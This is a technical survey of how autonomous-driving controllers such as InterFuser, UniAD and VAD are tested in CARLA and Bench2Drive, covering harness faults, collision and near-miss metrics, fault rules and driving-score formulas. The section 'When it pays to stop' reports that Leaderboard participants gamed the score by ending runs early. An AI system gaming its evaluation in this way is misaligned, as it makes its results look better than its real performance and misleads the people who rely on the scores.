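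Finally, the harness must distinguish software failures from driving failures. If the network's process stops and the car keeps following the last command, it may drive into a wall, and the log will show an ordinary collision. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) describes two precautions: restarting the simulator for every scenario, and stopping the whole batch if any commands don't come from a valid model output.

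### When the harness does part of the driving

UniAD and VAD output only a planned path, so Bench2Drive supplies the code that turns this path into steering. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this code often ignores the path.

The code calculates several candidate steering angles, including one to a spot about 4 m ahead on the network's own path and one to the target point, which comes from the route rather than the network. It uses the angle to the target point whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended course. This should smooth out small wobbles on straight roads and help with sudden turns. In some scenarios, however, the angle to the target point replaced the network's steering in more than half of all frames.

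Suppose a fault makes a network plan 3° to the right on a straight road. The target point lies straight ahead, so the harness steers at 0°, the car stays in its lane, and the test never reveals the fault. Steering by the target point instead of the network's plan can also cause a crash. If a parked van blocks the lane and the network plans to swerve by 12°, the target point behind the van may be at only 1°, and the harness then steers the car into the van.

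To measure the effect, the researchers disabled the replacement and repeated the test on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes that developers use for quick comparisons. They also wrote a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the target point. The table gives the driving scores, with the number of routes driven successfully in brackets. The last column includes a second correction, to the position of the target points.

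| Controller | Default harness | Network's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 (3) | 19.76 (0) | 26.06 (1) |
| VAD | 52.37 (3) | 52.49 (3) | 59.32 (3) |
| Constant-speed program | 48.57 (2) | not tested | not tested |

Under the default harness, UniAD and VAD look equally good. When each does its own steering, UniAD loses almost two thirds of its score and fails every route, while VAD drives as well as before. UniAD's plan had apparently contributed little to its driving under the default harness. This may be because, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed, UniAD recognises and predicts other traffic well but makes little use of this when it plans.

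On these ten routes, the program that can't see anything scored within five points of two of the most cited controllers in the field. The default score therefore hardly distinguishes those controllers from a program that wouldn't stop for pedestrians.

Ten routes are enough to support the main finding, although the sample is small. Each route contributes at most 10 points to the average, so UniAD's loss of 34 points must come from at least four routes. VAD's later gain of 7 points could come from a single route, so it is much weaker evidence.

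The score of 53.42 is still correct for UniAD combined with Bench2Drive's steering code. It is misleading when a paper presents it as the score of the network alone or compares it with the score of a controller that has its own steering code. Of the eight systems that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues evaluated, only UniAD and VAD use the default code. InterFuser was not among the eight, but it has its own PID controller for steering, so a harness that applies its commands unchanged avoids the problem. The fault may also have affected other studies of UniAD on Bench2Drive, including the delay measurements by Ji and colleagues.

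### Target points in unfamiliar places

The same study found a fault in the target points themselves. The harness first turns the route into a dense line of points about 1 m apart. In the training data for UniAD and VAD, the target point moved smoothly along this line at a median distance of 4.94 m ahead of the car, and 90% of the distances were between 4.06 and 6.60 m.

During evaluation, the harness removes some of the points from the line and picks the next remaining point more than 4 m away as the target point. This point may be very far away, and it jumps ahead by tens of metres when the car reaches it. The median distance from the car to the target point was 64.6 m for UniAD and 16.6 m for VAD. In 14% of UniAD's frames, the target point was behind the car.

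A network trained only on target points 5 m ahead can't be expected to respond sensibly to one at 65 m. The fault also affects networks that rely on commands, because each command is attached to a point on the route. The car may receive "turn right" too early, begin to turn, and then receive "go straight" in the middle of the junction, a combination of command and view that appears in no training example.

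Aghajanzadeh and colleagues replaced the route planner with one that moves along the dense line and never goes back. It skips any point behind the car or less than 4.06 m away. They took this distance from the training data and didn't adjust it to improve the score. The median fell to 6.3 m for UniAD and 6.1 m for VAD, and both drove better than with only the steering corrected.

The correction is incomplete for VAD. Some of its target points were still about 45 m away, and the share behind the car rose from 0.6% to 12.7%, because VAD sometimes left the route and the planner then directed it back. The researchers tested the new target points only with the corrected steering, so their effect with the default steering is unknown.

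With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 and VAD scored 46.2 across all 220 routes. VAD's result is close to the 42.4 that Ji and colleagues report as its standard Bench2Drive score.

InterFuser could have the same mismatch even though it computes its own steering, because its waypoint predictor is initialized with the target point. A tester who gives InterFuser a new route should measure how far ahead the route's target points lie and compare those distances with the ones in the training data.

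### Checks before believing a result

It takes almost no effort to run the constant-speed program as a trivial baseline on the same routes with the same harness. If it scores 48 and the controller scores 52, the test provides almost no evidence that the controller uses its cameras. The routes may be too easy, the scoring may be too lenient, or the harness may provide too much help.

Running the expert driver through the same harness checks the high end of the scale. PDM-Lite successfully drives 91% of Bench2Drive's routes, so if it suddenly fails half of them, the likely cause is a changed map, a wrong vehicle model or a badly converted route. The tester can also feed the expert's recorded path into the steering code, as if a network had planned it. The car should follow that path closely, including any swerve around a parked van. With Bench2Drive's default steering code it might not, and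 the tester would find the fault without running a network. To check the sensors, the tester can place the car where a training image was recorded and compare the new image with the old one.

The harness should also log each command as the controller issued it and as the car received it, along with how long the decision took. A short script can then count the frames in which the two versions differ. For a controller like InterFuser that returns its own commands, the count should be zero unless the tester is deliberately delaying commands. For a network that outputs only a path, the log should contain the steering angle the path implies and the angle the harness used. If these differ in half of all frames, the tester knows before looking at any score that the harness did much of the steering.

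## Defining a collision and a safety violation

A tester has to decide which events count as failures. Benchmarks penalise a list of events called *infractions*, such as hitting a cyclist or running a red light. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour often use the wider term *safety violation* for any breach of a stated safety requirement, whether or not a collision follows.

### Events the simulator can detect

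The harness attaches CARLA's collision sensor to the ego vehicle. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the sensor registers an event whenever the vehicle hits anything, including buildings and bushes. Each event gives the time, the other object and the impulse, which is the force of the contact added up over its duration. The sensor has no settings, so a light touch produces an event just as a head-on crash does.

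A tester can use the impulse to distinguish minor collisions from severe ones, because dividing it by the car's mass gives the change in speed. For an 1,800 kg car, an impulse of 900 N·s changes the speed by 0.5 m/s, roughly a parking bump, while 9,000 N·s changes it by 5 m/s.

The sensor produces a new event in every frame in which the contact continues. A car that scrapes along a wall for two seconds can therefore produce 40 events at 20 frames per second, and some program has to merge them into one collision. In CARLA, ScenarioRunner does this. It is the package that runs the scenarios and contains the checks for infractions. The release notes that CARLA publishes for it show how these checks have changed:

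| ScenarioRunner version | Change to the checks |
|---|---|
| 0.9.7 | Repeated "micro-collisions" with the same object no longer count separately. The red-light check no longer misses some offences, and the stop-sign check no longer reacts to a lane change near a stop sign. |
| 0.9.9 | A collision that pushes the car a long way no longer counts as several. |
| 0.9.10 | The collision check no longer ignores multiple collisions with scene objects. A faulty geometry function in the red-light check now works. |
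| 0.9.15 | New checks cover minimum speed, yielding to emergency vehicles and scenarios that take too long. |

Two studies could therefore report different numbers of collisions for identical drives. If a car hits a wall and later a lamp post, a version before 0.9.10 may record only one of the two collisions.

A red-light check has to combine the state of the light with the position of the car. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024), a program that searches for situations in which InterFuser misbehaves, monitors the light and the car's coordinates within the junction. InterFuser takes about four seconds to cross a 20 m junction, so it can enter legally and still be there when the light turns red. A check based only on whether the car was in the junction during a red light would wrongly report this as an offence. The check should use the state of the light when the car crossed the stop line.

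CARLA has another sensor for lane markings, which detects crossings from the map file rather than the visible road. If the two differ, the sensor can report a line that no camera could have seen. It also reports every marking the car crosses, including those crossed in a legal lane change. Yang and colleagues count only restricted crossings, such as those over a solid line. A different check in ScenarioRunner measures the share of the route driven outside the permitted lanes.

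CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists six infractions: collisions with pedestrians, with vehicles and with fixed objects, running a red light, running a stop sign, and driving off the road. Version 2.1 adds three more: failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, taking more than four minutes over certain scenarios that can block the car, and driving too slowly compared with nearby traffic. The speed rule can bring a penalty each time the car completes a quarter of the route. This could make a large difference to InterFuser, which reached only 5 m/s on clear freeways.

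The rule for ending a run also affects the collision count. Both versions of the Leaderboard stop a route if the car strays more than 30 m from it or takes no action for 180 seconds, but they do not stop it for a collision. A car can therefore hit three vehicles on one route and record three infractions. In the *SimADFuzz* tests, a run ends as soon as the car hits a vehicle or a pedestrian, so the same controller would record only one.

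Yang and colleagues also merge violations that are close together, with thresholds of 10 seconds and 30 m, into what they call "unique violations". These include speeding and getting stuck, though they acknowledge that ordinary congestion can cause a car to get stuck. Their program found 24 unique violations in one three-hour search, but they report only four collisions in total, so a reader who took "violation" to mean "crash" would greatly overestimate how often InterFuser crashes.

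Other simulators handle collisions differently. SUMO, which simulates traffic flow, never registers junction collisions at junctions of the type "unregulated". When it does register a collision between vehicles, it moves the following vehicle to the next stretch of its route by default. Anyone who moves a test from one simulator to another should first stage a few crashes and check that they appear in the log.

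### Measures for near misses

If a car passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare, the collision sensor registers nothing. To cover such cases, researchers calculate how close the car came to a crash. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested InterFuser against five requirements, two about safety margins and three about how well the car does its job:

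| Requirement | Measure | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Distance to the nearest object | Below 5 m |
| Avoid imminent crashes | Time to collision (TTC): distance ÷ relative speed, for the most urgent object | Below 1.0 s |
| Reach the destination | Distance driven ÷ length of the route | Below 100% |
| Drive smoothly | Jerk: change in acceleration ÷ time between readings | Above 0.9 m/s³ |
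| Keep pace with traffic | Speed difference: how far the car's speed lies outside a reasonable range | Above 0 m/s |

The formula uses the distance between the two objects' "positions", so the result depends on how position is defined. Suppose InterFuser stops 3 m behind another car at a red light. If distance is measured between the bumpers, this stop breaches the 5 m rule even though it isn't dangerous. If distance is measured between the centres of the cars, and both are 4.7 m long, it is 7.7 m and there is no breach. But the cars would then touch at 4.7 m, so a car closing in from behind would breach the rule only in the last 30 cm before a crash.

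**Time to collision (TTC)** assumes that both road users keep their present motion. If two cars travel side by side at the same speed, their relative speed is zero and TTC is infinite, even if they are only 1.6 m apart and a small swerve would make them collide. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, an entry in an online catalogue of such measures, recommends TTC for one car following another. It warns that TTC is much less valid at intersections, and in scenes with several road users unless the tester combines the values sensibly.

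According to the catalogue entry, the meaning of a TTC value also depends on what the car can do. At 5 m/s, a TTC of one second to a parked car means the parked car is 5 m away. InterFuser can stop in 2.3 m, so it can still easily avoid a crash. At 50 km/h, the car covers 14 m in one second but needs about 18 m to stop, so braking can no longer prevent the crash once TTC falls below one second. A one-second threshold is therefore cautious at InterFuser's speed but very lax in ordinary city traffic.

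*Worst Time To Collision (WTTC)* is a stricter measure that does not assume constant motion. Criticality Metrics defines it as the shortest time in which two road users could touch if each followed the worst trajectory physically available to it. If two cars are 1.6 m apart and each can accelerate sideways towards the other at 4 m/s², their relative acceleration is 8 m/s². Solving ½ × 8 × t² = 1.6 gives a WTTC of 0.63 s. The entry gives 1 s as a target value for classifying scenarios. By that standard, nearly all cars in neighbouring lanes count as critical whenever they are level with each other. WTTC is better suited to choosing which moments of a long recording to examine more closely, as the entry recommends.

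An episode in this study lasts at most five time steps of 40 simulator ticks each, or 10 seconds at the usual 20 ticks per second. InterFuser covers about 50 m in that time at its top speed, so on a longer route it would violate the route-completion requirement even with perfect driving. A collision also ends the episode, so one crash normally produces a route-completion violation as well.

**Jerk.** The 0.9 m/s³ limit is meant for comfort and is very low. If the readings are one tick apart, acceleration only has to change by 0.045 m/s² between them to reach it. The limit also conflicts with emergency braking. A car at 5 m/s whose braking builds up at 0.9 m/s³ takes 3.3 seconds and 11 m to stop, compared with the 2.3 m that InterFuser needs. A controller that always stayed within the limit would therefore hit a child who stepped out 5 m ahead.

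**Speed difference.** A reasonable speed is between R × v_mean and v_max, where v_mean is the average speed of the surrounding vehicles, with any speed above v_max counted as v_max, and R is a factor that relaxes the lower limit. If the other vehicles drive at 15 m/s and R is 0.5, the lower limit is 7.5 m/s. InterFuser at 5 m/s is then 2.5 m/s too slow, and it would keep violating the limit for as long as the road was clear. One vehicle can also shift the average considerably, because each scenario in the study contains only two other vehicles.

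The next table shows the collision sensor's result and the values of three of the measures in five situations. The gaps are those between the vehicles' bodies, and each measure's value is the worst it reached at any moment.

| Situation | Contact | Distance below 5 m | TTC below 1.0 s | Jerk above 0.9 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car waits 3 m behind another at a red light | No | Yes | No | No |
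| The car drives level with another at the same steady speed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Another car runs into it from behind while it waits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child steps out 3.5 m ahead, and the car brakes from 5 m/s and stops in time | No | Yes | Yes (0.7 s) | Yes |
| The car runs a red light at an empty junction at steady speed | No | No | No | No |

The best driving in the table, the emergency stop, breaches all three measures, while the worst, running the red light, breaches none. Distance and TTC describe how dangerous a situation is, but someone other than the controller may be entirely responsible for the danger. Low values help find situations worth examining, but a low value by itself doesn't show that the controller made a mistake.

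### How averaging can hide a crash

Every measure produces a value at each tick, so the tester has to reduce hundreds of values to one verdict. Wu and colleagues take the lowest TTC in each time step, average these values over the episode, and compare the average with 1.0 s.

Suppose the lowest TTC values in the five steps are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0 s, because the car crashes in the last one. The average is 3.2 s, so the episode contains a crash but no TTC violation. The crash would count as a violation only if the other four values averaged less than 1.25 s. If nothing is on a collision course during one of the steps, that step's TTC is infinite, and so is the average unless the program caps it.

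The same averaging makes other requirements stricter. The limit for speed difference is zero, so if the car is 0.5 m/s too slow in one step and within the range in the other four, the average is 0.1 m/s and the episode counts as a violation. Jerk has no upper bound, so one hard brake can push the average over the limit. But TTC can't fall below zero, which limits how far a single crash can lower its average, so an episode with a collision may not count as a violation.

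This could explain why the study's comparisons of TTC violations came out as zero or were impossible to compute, even though InterFuser crashed in some episodes. Wu and colleagues suggest that InterFuser handles the TTC requirement so strictly that violations are hard to trigger.

InterFuser's design gives this explanation some support, because its safety controller looks one second ahead and keeps a 2 m margin, which is close to a rule that keeps TTC above one second. But the look-ahead and margin don't help with a car that approaches from behind or one that the network fails to detect.

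But strict control can't explain the episodes that ended in a crash with another vehicle. If two cars close at a steady 3 m/s, their TTC is below 1.0 s for the last second before contact, or 20 ticks. Such a crash can occur without a TTC violation only if the calculation loses those ticks. Crashes into a barrier may be different, because the study's TTC reward covers only surrounding vehicles. Averaging therefore more likely explains the crashes with vehicles, while strict control may still explain the other episodes.

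Deciding between these explanations would require the lowest TTC at any single tick of each episode and, if the car crashed, the object it hit. If TTC almost never fell below 1.0 s in the episodes without a crash, InterFuser keeps a strict margin. If it often did, the averaging hid those violations too. Anyone with tick-by-tick logs could check this without running a new simulation. Repeating the scenarios with InterFuser's safety controller switched off would also show whether the margin disappears. The answer matters because Wu and colleagues rely on the strict-control explanation when they advise testers which search method to use.

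Taking the minimum distance over the whole episode would catch every crash, but it reflects only the closest conflict. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a T-junction. A car going straight brakes for a vehicle turning left across its path and comes within 5 m of it. Moments later it brakes again, 7 m from a vehicle that has just turned right. The minimum distance is 5 m, as it would be without the second conflict. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because one bad reading can produce a violation.

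Another option is TTA, the TTC at the moment the car begins to evade, which is described in the Criticality Metrics entry on TTC. In the example with the child, TTA is 0.7 s if the car brakes at once. If it brakes 0.2 s later, TTA is 0.5 s, and the car stops only 20 cm short. TTA measures how late the car reacts, but it is undefined if the car never reacts.

The minimum is the safest choice for a pass or fail verdict, provided that the tester checks isolated low readings. The tester can use the total time below the threshold to distinguish a momentary dip from ten seconds of tailgating. Averages are better suited to comparing driving styles.

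### Asking who was at fault

When another car hits InterFuser's car at a red light, CARLA's collision sensor registers an event for InterFuser's car. The Leaderboard's published criteria include nothing about fault. A tester could ignore all contacts that occur while InterFuser's car is standing still. That would exclude the collision at the light, but also any collision that occurred while the car was stopped in the middle of a junction for no reason.

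Foretellix, which sells software for testing automated vehicles, has a crash checker that records a crash for both objects but raises an issue only for the "main collision object". The number of failures therefore depends on how the software selects that object.

*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, replaces such choices with formulas. CARLA includes a sensor for it. For one car following another, RSS requires a distance of at least

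d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst: the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

If both cars drive at 5 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the required distance is 2.5 + 0.25 + 4.5 − 1.6, or about 5.7 m. When both cars are standing at a light, it shrinks to about 0.4 m, so stopping 3 m behind another car counts as safe. RSS also defines a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes therefore normally count as safe.

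If another car hits InterFuser from behind at the light, the rear car is to blame because it failed to keep its distance. If a car cuts in too closely, InterFuser is at fault only if it doesn't brake as the rules require.

The verdict still depends on the choice of parameters. If b_min is 3 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance in the example rises from 5.7 to 7.2 m, and a car following at 6 m goes from obeying the rule to breaking it. A report that uses RSS should give all the parameter values.

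Distance formulas also don't cover running a red light at an empty junction. To detect that, a tester needs traffic rules that a program can check. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of ADS* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) describes a proposal by the developer FiveAI for a "Digital Highway Code" to serve as a publicly described oracle for approving automated vehicles. With a public code, everyone could see why a car had failed, and two laboratories could reach the same verdict on the same drive.

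Traffic rules written for people are hard to turn into code. Under the British Highway Code, drivers should choose a speed at which they can stop "well within" the distance they can see to be clear, but a programmer has to put a number on "well within". Rules also have exceptions. In some ScenarioRunner scenarios, a parked obstacle forces the ego vehicle into the oncoming lane, so a simple lane rule would penalize the only way past. The version that introduced these scenarios also added commands for switching the wrong-direction and minimum-speed checks on and off, apparently for such situations.

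Li and colleagues design their tests so that any incident counts as a failure of the controller being tested, which spares them from judging fault afterwards. This keeps the oracle simple, but it works only if a competent driver could have handled the situation, which the tester has to establish beforehand.

Counting every contact also makes sense, because passengers get hurt whoever is to blame, and careful human drivers avoid many crashes that others would have caused. A fault rule can also miss real defects. Suppose a controller brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it. The rear car should have kept its distance, but the crash would not have happened without the controller's mistake. Similarly, if someone hits InterFuser from behind on a motorway, the other car is at fault under RSS, even though InterFuser's low speed was a large part of the danger.

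A tester can log every contact and record fault as a separate label, which keeps information that a count of at-fault collisions leaves out. Suppose that after a controller is updated, it still causes three collisions, but other cars hit it twelve times instead of seven. The increase would not appear in the at-fault count, but a tester with the full log would see it and check whether the new version brakes without reason.

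## Turning a drive into a score

A finished drive leaves the tester with a list of infractions and the distance the car covered. CARLA's Leaderboard combines them into a *driving score* for each route:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route the car completed. P is a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. The Leaderboard averages the scores of all routes. Its versions calculate P differently.

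Version 1.0, whose criteria CARLA still publishes, and version 2.0, described in CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiply the penalties. If the car commits n₁ infractions of the first type, n₂ of the second and so on, then

P = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × …

where each p is a fixed coefficient below 1. Version 2.1, in use since March 2025, adds the penalties up instead and divides:

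P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

| Infraction | Coefficient p (1.0 and 2.0) | Weight c (2.1) | P after one infraction (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
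| Exceeding the time limit of a scenario | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly, per quarter of the route | 0.70 at worst (2.0 only) | up to 0.40 | 0.71 at worst |

If the car drives off the road, the Leaderboard subtracts that share of the route from P instead of applying a fixed coefficient, so the off-road distance earns no points.

The first infraction lowers P by about the same amount under both formulas, but later ones lower it much less under the new one. After five collisions with vehicles, P is 0.08 under the old formula and 0.22 under the new one.

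The coefficients determine how the score trades off safety against progress. A car that knocks down one pedestrian and reaches its destination scores 50, the same as a car that drives faultlessly but gets stuck halfway.

Five kinds of event end a route early in all three versions: straying more than 30 m from the route, taking no action for 180 simulated seconds, losing the connection between simulator and client for 60 seconds, exceeding the route's time limit, and an error in the controller's code. None of them has a penalty coefficient, so the car keeps the score it has at that moment.

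### When it pays to stop

A car can therefore end its own run by standing still for three minutes. Suppose it hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route. Its score depends on where it stops:

| Stops after | Vehicles hit | Score under 1.0 and 2.0 | Score under 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 3 | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 4 | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the old formula, the car gets its highest score by stopping halfway. The same happens on a route of any length if the collisions are evenly spaced. After k collisions, driving on to the next one multiplies the completed distance by (k + 1)/k and the penalty factor by 0.6. Together, these changes raise the score only if k is less than 1.5, so the score peaks at the second collision and then falls.

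In December 2024, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues described this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* and proposed a change to the metric. The organisers changed the formula three months later. In CARLA Leaderboard's *CARLA AD Leaderboard 2.1*, they explain that participants had found they could score higher by ending the simulation partway than by trying to finish. Teams were then looking for "the best possible moment to stop" instead of improving their controllers. The organisers left the routes and scenarios unchanged, but advise against comparing 2.1 scores with 2.0 scores.

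The old formula was especially harsh on the long routes of version 2.0. The training routes average 9 km and the validation routes 12 km, and Zimmerlin and colleagues count around 100 scenarios per route. A car that handled 95 scenarios perfectly and hit a vehicle in each of the other five would score 7.8. The same drive would score 22.2 under version 2.1.

Real scores were just as low. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) gives 6.8 as the highest driving score on Leaderboard 2.0. The best entry in the comparison by Zimmerlin and colleagues, CarLLaVA, scored 6.9 and completed only 18.1% of the distance. Low completion doesn't prove that a team stopped its car on purpose, because a car can also get stuck or lose its way.

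The new formula removes the incentive to stop, but only if infractions come at a steady rate. If S is the sum 1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … so far, driving on raises the score when R grows by a larger percentage than S. A car that has completed 80% of its route without an infraction has S = 1. If it then finishes the route but hits a vehicle on the way, R grows by 25% and S by 70%, so the score drops from 80 to 59. A controller that could recognise a dangerous last stretch would still score higher by stopping before it. On the Leaderboard's secret test routes, however, a team can't know in advance where that stretch is.

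### Why the averages don't multiply

The Leaderboard multiplies completion by the penalty factor for each route and then averages the results, so the driving score can differ from the product of the two averages. InterFuser's entry on the public Leaderboard in June 2022 had an average completion of 88.23% and an average penalty factor of 0.84. The product of these averages is 74.1, while Shao and colleagues report a driving score of 76.18.

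Two made-up controllers show how much the order matters. Each drives two routes, and each has an average completion of 80% and an average factor of 0.8:

- Controller A completes one route without an infraction. On the other it gets 60% of the way with a factor of 0.6. It scores 100 and 36, or 68 on average.
- Controller B completes one route with a factor of 0.6 and gets 60% of the way on the other without an infraction. It scores 60 twice.

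The score exceeds the product of the averages if a car tends to incur smaller penalties on the routes where it gets furthest, as InterFuser did. CarLLaVA's score on Leaderboard 2.0 is 6.9, below the product of 7.6, so it tended to incur larger penalties on the routes where it got further. The score therefore can't be calculated from the two averages, and it doesn't show by itself whether a car lost points through infractions or unfinished routes.

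### One controller, five scores

Shao and colleagues report five driving scores for the complete InterFuser:

| Test | Routes | Driving score | Completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Short | 10 routes of 100–500 m | 94.95 | 95.19 |
| CARLA 42 Routes | 42 routes in six towns | 91.84 | 97.12 |
| Public Leaderboard 1.0 | 100 secret routes | 76.18 | 88.23 |
| Town05 Long, comparison with other controllers | 10 routes of 1–2 km | 68.31 | 94.97 |
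| Town05 Long, ablations | 10 routes of 1–2 km | 51.6 | 88.9 |

The last two rows have the same name but differ by almost 17 points, far more than the reported spreads of 1.9 and 3.4. The most likely cause is a difference in the events staged during the drives. An appendix figure about the safety margin is labeled "Town05 Long with adversarial events", meaning events such as a pedestrian running out from a hidden place. The discussion of the ablations also describes such events as very common. The comparison with other controllers has no such label, so it probably used ordinary traffic or fewer staged events. This explanation is uncertain because the paper elsewhere describes adversarial events as part of all its benchmarks.

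The second-best controller in the comparison scored 44.8, so InterFuser leads by 23.5 points with one figure and by 6.8 with the other. Anyone who quotes a "Town05 Long" score therefore needs to say which events the test included.

Some benchmarks also change the formula but keep the score's name. *LangProp* (2024) points out that Longest6, a set of long routes in dense traffic, sets the stop-sign coefficient to 1.0, so a car loses no points for ignoring stop signs. Leaderboards 1.0 and 2.0 both multiply their penalties, but *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024) warns against comparing their scores because version 2.0 has harder situations, such as car doors that open into the lane.

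### Bench2Drive and its success rate

Most papers on new end-to-end controllers now report scores on Bench2Drive. *Bench2Drive* (2024) criticises the driving score on long routes for its high variance. With the red-light coefficient of 0.70, for example, running one light lowers a route's score from 90 to 63, and running a second lowers it to 44.1. The benchmark therefore uses 220 routes of only about 150 m, each built around one safety-critical situation, with an average of five routes for each of 44 scenario types. It also groups the routes by five skills (merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs) and reports a result for each.

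Short routes make it much easier to see what went wrong. If a car fails a 150 m route with one cut-in, the cut-in is the obvious place to look. But Bench2Drive is easier in one respect, because controllers have seen all of its towns in training, as Zimmerlin and colleagues note. The TransFuser++ controller in their study scored 84.2 on Bench2Drive, while nearly the same controller scored 5.6 on the long secret routes of Leaderboard 2.0.

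Bench2Drive also reports a *success rate*, the share of routes that the car completes without a disqualifying infraction. This rate can distinguish controllers with equal driving scores. A car that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each has a driving score of 60 and a success rate of 0%. A car that drives 60% of the routes perfectly and never moves on the rest also has a driving score of 60, but its success rate is 60%.

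Bench2Drive treats slow driving more leniently than Leaderboard 2.0, on which it is based. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring Bench2Drive routes. The "CARLA v2" protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 for a slow-driving infraction. The Bench2Drive protocol leaves slow driving out of the score, reports speed relative to other traffic as a separate "efficiency" value, and allows more time per route. Papers also define the success rate differently. Wang and colleagues count a route as successful only if the car commits no infractions, while *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) excludes only routes with a disqualifying infraction.

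The controller Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first protocol and 73.86 under the second. Published scores for other controllers differ by very different amounts:

| Controller | CARLA v2 protocol | Bench2Drive protocol | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 52.80 | 59.95 | 7.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 8.0 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.1 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 21.3 |
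| ThinkTwice | 39.88 | 62.44 | 22.6 |

VAD and ThinkTwice have the same score in the first column but are 20 points apart in the second. Part of these differences may come from separate runs or settings, since the two columns come from different studies. But no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

Even specialists can confuse the protocols. Wang and colleagues use scores from the Bench2Drive protocol, but they attribute the modest score of SafeDrive, a cautious controller, partly to penalties for slow driving, which Bench2Drive does not include.

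The lenient protocol would suit InterFuser, whose safety controller limits it to 6.5 m/s. However, a public list of *Bench2Drive* scores with more than 40 entries doesn't include InterFuser, and its 2022 scores can't be used instead. InterFuser scored 94.95 on Town05 Short, slightly more than the best sensor-based controller in the next table scored on Bench2Drive in 2026, but the routes are too different to show which of the two drives better.

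### Scores in 2026

In October 2026, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues published new runs of eight systems on all 220 routes, using each system's released network. They corrected the harness faults that had distorted the steering and the target points for UniAD and VAD. PDM-Lite and CaRL read the simulator's true state, while the other six drive from sensor data.

| System | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Average score on failed routes |
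|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 96.59 | 91.19 | 61 |
| TFv6 | 94.47 | 85.91 | 61 |
| SimLingo | 87.68 | 71.23 | 57 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 87.17 | 70.00 | 57 |
| CaRL | 81.82 | 57.27 | 57 |
| Orion | 75.33 | 51.14 | 50 |
| VAD | 46.18 | 17.89 | 34 |
| UniAD | 37.58 | 10.96 | 30 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because every successful route scores 100. TFv6 gets 85.91 points from its successes. The remaining 8.56 points come from the 14.09% of routes it failed, an average of 61 points per failed route.

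The top five systems all average about 60 points on the routes they fail, which is the score left after a single collision with a vehicle. They differ mainly in how many routes they fail. UniAD and VAD also score much lower on each failed route, because they commit several infractions or don't get far.

Nguyen and colleagues introduced TFv6, the latest version of TransFuser, together with their more careful expert. TFv6's driving score is only two points below PDM-Lite's, but its success rate is 86%, compared with 91% for PDM-Lite. TFv6 failed 31 routes, each about 150 m long.

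A second paper from the same group, *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026), lists TFv6 with a slightly higher driving score, 94.70, but a success rate of only 82.1%. It also introduces CLAP-AD, an add-on that lets a user request a speed. TFv6 with CLAP-AD scores 92.30 and succeeds on 75% of routes. SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive score lower in the same table, at 89.15 and 89.07. AlignDrive has the highest score on the public list, which includes neither TFv6 nor SparseDriveV2.

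Scores for the same older controller vary by more than many of the improvements that new papers report. VAD's first score on Bench2Drive was 42.35. *Bench2Drive-Plan*, from November 2026, gives it 38.65 in one table and 44.31 as the starting point of an experiment, and the run with the corrected harness gave 46.18. A new controller that scores 45 could therefore appear about six points better than VAD or about one point worse, depending on which figure its paper quotes.

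The same paper tested planners that receive the exact positions of all road users. The best, PLUTO, scored only 64.74, about 20 points below SimLingo's published score. When the researchers gave PLUTO features from VAD's camera-based perception instead, its score fell by three points. Exact positions evidently aren't enough for a high score. However, these planners use Bench2Drive's standard steering code, which sometimes overrides a planned path, so the scores may not reflect exactly how well they plan.

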